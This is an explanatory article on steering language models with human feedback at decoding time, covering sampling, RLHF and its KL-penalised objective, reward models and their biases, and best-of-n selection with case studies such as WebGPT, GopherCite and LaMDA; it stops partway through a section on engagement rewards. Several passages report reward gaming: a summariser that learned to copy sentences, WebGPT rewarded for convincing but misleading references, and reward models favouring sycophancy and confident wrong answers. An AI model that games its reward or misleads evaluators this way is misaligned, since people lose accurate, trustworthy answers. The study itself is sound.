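# Human feedback at decoding time in language generation

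## How language models write and how human feedback usually changes them

Human feedback at decoding time uses human judgements to steer a language model while it generates text, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The judgements can come directly from the user or from a second model trained to predict what people would think of a text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a better-known way to use such judgements. It has the same mathematical target but does change the weights, and it helped shape assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

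### From next-token probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model behind several of the experiments described below, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. For a text of three tokens:

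P(y₁ y₂ y₃) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · P(y₃ | y₁ y₂)

The model's output at each step is the full list of probabilities, and picking a token from the list is a separate decision, a point on which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, insists. Decoding is the procedure that makes this decision, token after token, until the text ends. Suppose that the text so far is "The soup was" and that the model gives these probabilities:

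| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| very | 0.40 |
| cold | 0.35 |
| salty | 0.20 |
| all other tokens together | 0.05 |

Greedy search always takes the most probable token, here "very", so it can miss a more probable continuation. If the most likely token after "very" is "good", with probability 0.3, greedy search produces "very good", which has probability 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12. If a full stop follows "cold" with probability 0.6, "cold." has probability 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the best few. A beam of width two would still hold "cold" after the first step and would find the more probable continuation.

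Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "very" comes up 40% of the time. Most systems adjust the probabilities first. A temperature T raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one; at T = 0.5, "very" rises to about 50% and "salty" falls to about 12%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps the three named tokens in the example, but only one or two where the next word is nearly certain.

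Samplers cut off the tail because the risk of choosing an implausible token accumulates over a text. If such tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ calculates, a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one, and everything after it is conditional on the mistake. But the cut also removes good words. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's actual next token fell outside the cut-off. This happened about 18% of the time with top-k sampling at k = 10, and about 8% of the time with either top-k at k = 50 or nucleus sampling at p = 0.9.

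### Why the most probable text is often not the best

A language model learns its probabilities from human writing, and people like its text better as it becomes more probable, but only up to a point. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences to which a model had assigned different probabilities. Ratings rose with probability and then fell, a pattern now known as the likelihood trap.

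The most probable text can be badly flawed. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a news story about unicorns using beam search with a width of 32, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. At widths of 64 and above, the most probable continuation the search found was to stop immediately. Translation models had a similar defect. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) replaced beam search with exact search on an English–German test set and found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search had given usable translations partly because it failed to find the most probable ones.

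The most probable text tends to differ from human text for several reasons. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, which can favour short outputs. Repetition also reinforces itself, and in Holtzman's experiments a phrase became more probable each time it recurred. A more general reason is that the most probable sequence can be atypical, which Aboulalaâ illustrates with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A hundred heads in a row is the most likely single sequence of a hundred tosses, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, and an ordinary sequence contains around ten tails. Human text is like the ordinary sequence. According to *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022), text that people rate highly tends to carry about as much surprise as the model's output does on average (its entropy), while the most probable text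 carries much less.

Most of this evidence comes from old models, and ordinary instruction-following models have become less prone to loops. But the problem has returned in models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models and found that all of them looped at low temperature. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Beam search is still used in tasks such as translation, where the input largely fixes the output.

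Better search for probable text therefore does not reliably give better text. The probabilities also do not distinguish what people write from what readers want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model ought to know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. Information about what readers want has to come from another source, usually human judgements.

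### RLHF in three steps

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an early version of the method for large language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The method starts from a reference model, which today has usually already been trained on examples of good responses.

The first step is to collect comparisons, in which people pick the best of several responses the reference model generated for the same prompt. Ziegler's team asked for a choice among four because they had found that people could not give consistent absolute scores. Choices are also noisy, and the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They agreed with the labelers they had hired only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

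The second step is to fit a reward model to these choices. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y), which should be higher for the responses people chose. In the third step, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the adjustment.

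After training on 5,000 comparisons of the style of short story continuations, people preferred the adjusted model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. In summarisation, after 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had not intended to reward copying, and suspected that labelers were using it as a quick test of accuracy.

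### The penalty and the tilted distribution

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the adjusted model gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the adjusted model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the adjusted model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ziegler's team let their sentiment model move 10 nats from the reference model, which is about as far as a model would move if it always gave one response that the reference model gives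 once in 22,000 draws.

RLHF looks for the distribution π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses drawn from π and β sets the price of each nat. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are still trustworthy, and it preserves coherence and variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the optimum is a model that gives only the highest-scoring response, every time. This would be so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

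The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra give it. Writing out both terms as one sum and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

−β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) )

The lower part of the fraction is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), gives the tilted distribution:

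π_tilt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of this distribution the objective is

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_tilt)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π_tilt. The unique optimum is therefore the tilted distribution, which is the reference model's distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

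Take a prompt with just three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 5 | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.29 | under 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 | under 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | over 0.99 |

At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 1.55 with a penalty of 0.68 nats, so the objective is 0.87. Always giving response C would bring a reward of 3 but a penalty of 3 nats, for an objective of about zero. Temperature sampling follows from the same kind of trade-off for single tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is the exact solution when a decoder maximises the average token score plus a bonus for entropy.

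With real text, nobody can sample directly from the tilted distribution. The total Z(x) runs over every possible response, and a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of only twenty tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the formula as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective. Sampling is also difficult because a language model generates one token at a time, while the reward applies to finished text. Tilting the choice of the next token correctly would require, for each candidate token, the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might generate after it.

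Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids computing Z(x) by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Z(x) cancels when only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt matters. DPO can then fit the weights directly to the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

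### Two routes to the same distribution

The formula for the tilted distribution contains a reference model and a reward but doesn't specify how to combine them. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model supplies the prior beliefs, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the updated result. Statisticians have two broad ways of handling a distribution that they can write down but not compute. One is to fit a simpler distribution to it, as RLHF does by adjusting weights until the model comes close. The other is to produce samples that behave as if they came from it, which can be done at decoding without changing the reference model. The simplest version is a filter that discards an unacceptable response and draws another. Best-of-n, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, is nearly as simple.

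Ziegler's team had already used both training and decoding in one experiment. They trained a model with PPO against a known reward, and they estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the trained model still fell well short of the estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. At larger KL divergences, training kept finding higher rewards, but the team could no longer feasibly draw enough samples to make the estimate. The number of samples needed is a basic limit on decoding. If the reference model gives the desired kind of response once in 22,000 draws, decoding needs 22,000 draws on average to find one and must repeat the sampling for each request, whereas training does most of its computation in advance.

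Recent decoding methods such as *ETS* (2026) and *EXACT* (2026) still begin from the same closed-form solution. Separating the target distribution from the method used to approximate it also makes failures easier to diagnose. A system can have the wrong target because its reward misrepresents what people want, or it can approximate the right target badly. More samples or training help only with the second problem, and can make the first one worse.

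### Kinds of feedback, and where human preference ends

RLHF is only one combination of choices about feedback. In their survey Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, sort the field by four questions:

- What is the format of the feedback? People can give scores, rankings, comments in words, corrections, or marks on particular errors.
- What is its objective? Most work aims at making a model more helpful, which includes doing its task well, or less harmful.
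- When does it come into use, in training or at decoding?
- Is it modelled? A system can use people's judgements directly or train a feedback model to predict them.

Standard RLHF uses human rankings during training, through a feedback model called a reward model. Using the same reward model at decoding time instead gives best-of-n. Other systems also work at decoding time but respond directly to the user's own words, for instance by storing past corrections and retrieving them when a similar request comes in. The survey by Fernandes and colleagues treats feedback as a single function from texts to judgements, which they acknowledge is a simplification because different people often judge the same text differently.

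Some related methods use similar search without human preferences. When the task is to write a program or solve a mathematics problem, a checker can run tests or verify the result, so a decoder can generate many candidates and keep one that passes. Ji and colleagues designed a sampler for systems that draw several answers and then vote on them, rerank them or verify them. At a high temperature, it raised a small model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 53.0% to 71.6%. The correctness of these answers doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas a feedback model estimates an opinion, so searching for high scores can turn up responses whose scores are too high.

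## Training a model to predict human judgements

People can't judge every candidate that a decoder produces, so most systems rely on a feedback model trained on judgements collected in advance.

### Forms of feedback

Fernandes and colleagues illustrate several forms of feedback with a Portuguese sentence meaning that Portuguese food is the best in the world. A system translated it as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." The table below extends their example.

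| Form | Example | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down | One click | How bad the text is, and why |
| Score | 2 stars out of 5 | Little time, but people use the scale differently | Reasons, and small differences between similar texts |
| Direct assessment | 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 | Several ratings, to average out noise | Reasons |
| Ranking | A translation with "best" ranks above this one | Reading several texts | How much better the winner is, and whether it is any good |
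| Error spans (MQM) | "worst": major accuracy error; "are": minor fluency error | A professional translator's time | The right wording, and merits such as style |
| Edit | "worst" becomes "best", "are" becomes "is" | Skill and writing time | Which change mattered more |
| Written comment | "This reverses the meaning" | Writing time, and work to interpret it | Anything the writer did not mention |
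| Implicit signal | The user stops using the translator | Almost nothing | Whether the text was the reason |

Direct assessment and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) come from machine translation research. In direct assessment, a rater scores a translation on a continuous scale. In MQM, a professional translator marks each error and records its type and severity. A common weighting assigns five points to a major error and one to a minor error, so a translation with one of each receives a penalty of six.

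Rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores, and a ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons. But a ranking of four bad responses looks the same as a ranking of four good ones. Raters who score a text on its own may overlook better alternatives and rate it too highly. Implicit signals, such as votes on Reddit or whether a user continues a conversation, are plentiful but less accurate.

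Richer feedback does not always add much to a simple choice between two responses. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset in which each annotator recorded a choice, a score and written reasons. The choice alone held most of the information needed to predict the majority's preference. This comparison favours simple choices, because the majority preference is a tally of them. The written reasons were much more useful for predicting how strongly an annotator preferred the winning response.

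### Fitting scores to judgements

When people give scores, a feedback model can learn to reproduce them by minimising the squared error. If a person gives response y a score of s, the loss is

( r(x,y) − s )²

A prediction of 3.2 for a text that a person rated 4 has a loss of 0.64.

Comparisons need a different loss because they contain no target number. Most reward models use one based on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. Write y₊ for the response that a person chose and y₋ for the one they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability:

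P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ( r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice:

−log σ( r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋) )

Suppose response A's reward is one point higher than response B's. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the other's, and the adjustment is larger when the choice was unexpected. The formula also assumes that all responses lie on a single scale, so if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to C must be 88%.

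The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine the overall level of the rewards. Best-of-n picks the same response after this shift, and the tilted distribution is also unchanged, because the extra factor exp(100/β) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x).

The level does matter when a system compares responses to different prompts, such as when it keeps the best 30% of a large collection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* by training small reward models on human ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its responses, while another learned only the differences. The differences-only version was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct,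 against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower. The levels in existing reward models also contain some useful information. Subtracting each prompt's average reward made selection across prompts worse for all six public models tested, including three trained only on pairwise preferences.

Large gaps are also hard to measure. With a gap of 10, people would choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, so distinguishing a gap of 10 from a gap of 12 would take an enormous dataset. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether comparisons define any numerical reward beyond an ordering, and proposes assessing reward models by how often they pick the wrong winner in a pair.

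### Reward models that write out a judgement

A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number, but a generative reward model writes text instead. Given a typical prompt, from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), the model writes a brief explanation and then the number of the best response. The explanation comes first so that the model can use it when choosing. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model, which is then called an "LLM judge". Others train a model to write critiques, or use reinforcement learning to train it to reason before giving a score.

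Writing out a judgement helps most when the answer takes reasoning to check. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models and judges on 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct response and three incorrect ones. Skywork-Reward-V2, a model with 8 billion parameters that outputs only a number, did best overall, averaging 84.1% against 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. But Gemini led in mathematics, by 89.8% to 77.6%. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) also found number-only models ahead overall and generative models ahead on reasoning when the texts were long.

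A judge's accuracy depends on how it is used. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, obtained scores from the same 7-billion-parameter model in four ways, and its accuracy on pairs ranged from 44% to 67%. Rating each response separately gave the lowest accuracy, probably in part because the test counts ties as errors. Many judges also favour a response because of its position in the pair. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites, therefore runs every comparison twice with the order swapped. This doubles the computation, which is already heavy because the judge generates text for every verdict. The method in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) saves some computation by drawing five quick answers and reasoning at length only if they disagree.

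### How accurate the predictions are

*RewardBench 2* mostly tests whether a model can recognise correct answers. Predicting people's choices is harder. *DualEval* (2026) used pairs of chatbot answers in which people clearly preferred one. A proprietary reward model picked the preferred answer 74% of the time on general prompts and 88% of the time in mathematics, compared with 60% and 71% for a public model.

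Accuracy on pairs can make a model look better at selection than it is. To pick the best of four responses, it has to score that response above the other three. If its errors were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would mean success 34% of the time (0.7³). Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on sets of four responses in different styles, where each prompt called for one of the styles. The highest accuracy was 70% on pairs and 49% at picking the right response out of four. Long documents are also difficult. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), the Skywork model that led *RewardBench 2* chose correctly between two research reports 68% of the time but put only 30% of sets of four in the right order.

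A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it selects answers, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Malik and colleagues generated 16 candidates per prompt with one language model and let each of 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers across seven test sets, most of which a program can mark. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also reports that a training method with higher accuracy on pairs was better at choosing among four responses.

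The link between a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences and its results in best-of-n is weaker for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they predicted individual users' preferences and by their best-of-n results. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.26, and for two older benchmarks it was 0.09.

Reward model benchmarks are a poorer guide to RLHF than to best-of-n, which is closer to the benchmark task because both involve picking one response from a small fixed set. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO training. Those that shared a base model with the language model being trained all gave similar results if their benchmark scores were decent, but some high scorers with a different base model gave poor results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores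 on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse RLHF results.

### When people disagree

Some errors are unavoidable because people disagree about which response is better. If 70% of people prefer response A, a model that always predicts A will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no model can do better without information about who is choosing. An accuracy of 74% on individual choices may therefore be closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks.

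*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how common disagreement is in software engineering. In one dataset, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code, from 0 to 4. All six gave the same rating to only 8.5% of the messages for how well they described the change, and to 21% for how well they explained the reason for it. For nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

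Researchers often reduce such ratings to their median and measure how well an LLM judge agrees with it. This can make a judge look better than people, because the median is less noisy than the individual ratings used to represent human performance. A fairer comparison by He and colleagues tested each person against the median of the others. In this comparison, the best LLM judges from three earlier studies fell below the human level overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

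People may see the same qualities in a text and still weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared 21 pairs of responses that language models had disagreed about. Their agreement was 58% on which response was better overall, but 93% on particular attributes, such as which was more specific. LLM judges showed the same pattern in a much larger test. When Cao and colleagues kept the judges' verdicts on 87 attributes but learned new weights for the attributes from reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

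A single reward can't represent a split between people with different preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B is 1 whether everyone has a 73% chance of choosing A, or 73% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B.

### Length and other biases

Reward models also learn features that merely accompany good answers, the best-known being length. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the responses people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight skew.

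A longer answer may also contain more information, so Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems to separate length from quality in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem they generated a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded version of about 480 words and a wrong answer of about 180 words. A model without length bias would score both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually favoured it once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

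The right correction also depends on whose preferences the model should predict. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose response tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for the problem using real chatbot comparisons in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

Fein and colleagues found several other biases in the five reward models they tested. All five favoured confident wrong answers over hedged ones, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. To correct such biases, they found a direction in a model's internal activations that separated, for example, padded answers from concise ones, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its reward. This reduced the biases for length, confidence and answer position. It worked less well against sycophancy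 (rewarding agreement with the user) and a preference for the style of particular language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing one bias can shift the pressure to others, which matters when a decoder selects strongly for high scores.

### What can be learned well enough to select good responses

More data can't always make a learned reward reliable for selection. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a simplified case in which every response is either good or bad, and the reference model produces a good one with probability at least γ. Each training prompt comes with k sampled responses, labelled good or bad. Given k responses to a new prompt, the system must choose a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

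One example shows why learning to label responses can be the wrong approach. Suppose that responses differ only in bluntness, that people accept anything up to some limit, and that the limit varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. No amount of training data reveals the limit for a new prompt, so a model that labels responses good or bad will make mistakes, and selecting by its labels can fail. But choosing the least blunt of the sampled responses always works if at least one of them is good.

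Hanneke and colleagues prove that a system can learn to select good responses if and only if the "alignment dimension" is finite. This dimension measures how freely the winners of pairs can vary. For d pairs of responses, each with its prompt, there are 2^d ways to call one response in each pair good and the other bad. If every one of these ways is consistent with some reward that might be the true one, knowing the winners of some pairs reveals nothing about the rest. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists. In the bluntness example it is zero, because a blunter response is never good when a milder one is bad.

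One method trains a model to compare responses instead of scoring them, using pairs with one good and one bad response. It then holds a tournament in which every candidate meets every other. If the model judges every mixed pair correctly, each good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only other bad ones and so finishes with fewer wins. The guarantee requires (1/γ) · log(2/ε) samples. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 53 samples and 1,378 comparisons per prompt, whereas best-of-n would need only 53 scores.

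The theorem does not yet cover ordinary reward models, because it assumes responses labelled good or bad, while most preference data record only which of two responses a person liked better. Hanneke and colleagues leave that case open. They also leave open whether a reward with more than two levels, learned in advance, could avoid the failure in the bluntness example.

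## Generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one

Best-of-n draws n complete responses independently from the reference model and returns the one that the feedback model scores highest. Because the method needs only samples and scores, outside developers can apply it to models whose weights are private. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) gives GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples of such models.

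### How often the selected response wins

Suppose a system returns the best of four responses, and a judge compares it with one fresh response from the same model. The model has now produced five responses in the same way, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh one comes top one time in five, and the selected one wins the other four. In general,

win rate = n / (n + 1)

The win rate is n/(n + 1) if the feedback model is also the judge and no two responses have the same score. A tie counts as half a win and lowers the rate, so n/(n + 1) is an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

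| n | Win rate by the feedback model's own scores | KL divergence from the reference model, by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 nats |

Each row in the table takes four times as much computation as the one before. The first quadrupling adds 14 percentage points to the win rate, and the next adds 4.

### How far selection moves the output

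The last column comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, replace each response's score with its rank u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. A fresh response is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. All n responses rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response with rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses:

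log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

For the best of n responses, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

Many papers treated the formula for the divergence between best-of-n and the reference model as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that ranks vary continuously, which is nearly true when every response is individually rare. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. A system that always gave the good response would diverge from the reference model by log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the true divergence can never exceed that. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

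The error is small for long, varied answers. If no response has a probability above one in a million, their bound puts the error below 0.01 nats at n = 64. The error is larger for prompts with a few likely answers. When they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around n = 20. Studies that relied on the formula therefore overestimated how far best-of-n was from the reference model.

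### Why best-of-n comes close to the tilted distribution

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n·exp((n − 1)·log u), which has the form of a tilted distribution with reward log u and β = 1/(n − 1). The distribution with the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence is a tilted distribution with reward u, because the average of u is the win rate. Near the top of the ranking, where most selected responses lie, log u and u rise at almost the same rate, so the two distributions are nearly the same. At 0.64 nats, the highest possible win rate is 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4. At 1.84 nats, the highest possible win rate and the win rate of best-of-16 are both 94.1%.

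The three-response example from the first section shows the same thing with ties. The reference model generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and C has the highest reward. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens 24% of the time (0.7⁴). It returns C if at least one draw is C, which happens 19% of the time, and B in the remaining 57%. The tilted distribution that uses win rate as its reward and has the same KL divergence gives A 24%, B 56% and C 20% of the time.

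Best-of-n matches a tilted distribution whose reward is based on rank. An ordinary tilted distribution also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. If C's reward rose from 3 to 30, the ordinary tilted distribution at β = 1 would put nearly all its probability on C, but best-of-4 would still return C only 19% of the time. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable as it was, so a very rare response stays rare.

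### Tests with human evaluators

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested best-of-n with a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser and answered questions with quotations from its sources. They trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons between answers. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The largest system, with 175 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward.

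Evaluators preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The win rate would have been close to 98.5% if judged by the reward model's own scores. The difference reflects both the reward model's errors and disagreement among people.

The same evaluators preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers removed the citations, and new evaluators with minimal instructions preferred the best-of-64 answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. The second comparison is less informative because the two kinds of answer differed in style and many Reddit questions attract only a few quick replies.

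Nakano and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time, a smaller gain than best-of-n gave, and combining the two methods helped little. They suggest that best-of-n had an advantage in web research because the system could visit many more pages and judge the results afterwards. Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied, which gave best-of-n less to choose from.

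GopherCite, a similar system from DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and supported each answer with one verbatim quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked people whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The table gives the share of answers that passed both tests. The questions came from ELI5 and Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with mostly short answers.

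| System | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and selection | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

The margins of error are six to eight points, so selection clearly helped on both sets, but we can't tell which of the two systems with selection is better. Part of the gain probably came from choosing better sources, since each candidate answer drew on a different search result from the previous one. Most of the improvement came from the first few samples.

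GopherCite also replied "I don't know" if the highest score fell below a fixed threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and more than 80% of those to ELI5 passed both tests. A fixed threshold requires scores that are comparable between questions. GopherCite's reward model was also trained to predict whether an individual answer was plausible and supported, which may have helped with this.

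The raters had judged whether answers were supported, not whether they were true, and the system became better at giving supported answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers, 59.3% of its answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Nakano and colleagues warn of a related problem in WebGPT, which was rewarded in training for choosing references that evaluators would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole.

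### Combining several scores

A chatbot's response can be good in some respects and unacceptable in others. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters, handled this with separate predictions of several human judgements. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, collected labels for whether responses were safe, sensible, specific and interesting. At decoding time, the system discarded any candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the others by

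3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and returned the top one. If "Me too" has predicted probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, its total is 3.0. A fuller reply with 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30 scores 3.8 and wins. Ranking by sense alone would have favoured the blander reply. An earlier study had found that a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" was sensible 70% of the time. With the safety threshold, unlike a single weighted sum, a very interesting response can't make up for being unsafe.

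LaMDA scored better than the original model on every measure, and crowdworkers judged 92.3% of its responses sensible. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the researchers had also used the same predictions to choose 800,000 turns of dialogue for further training, and the original model already picked the best of 16 candidates by probability and length.

### Selecting for engagement

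Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour instead of paying people to compare responses. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had trained further on novels. It generated four responses to each message, and a reward model with 124 million parameters picked one.

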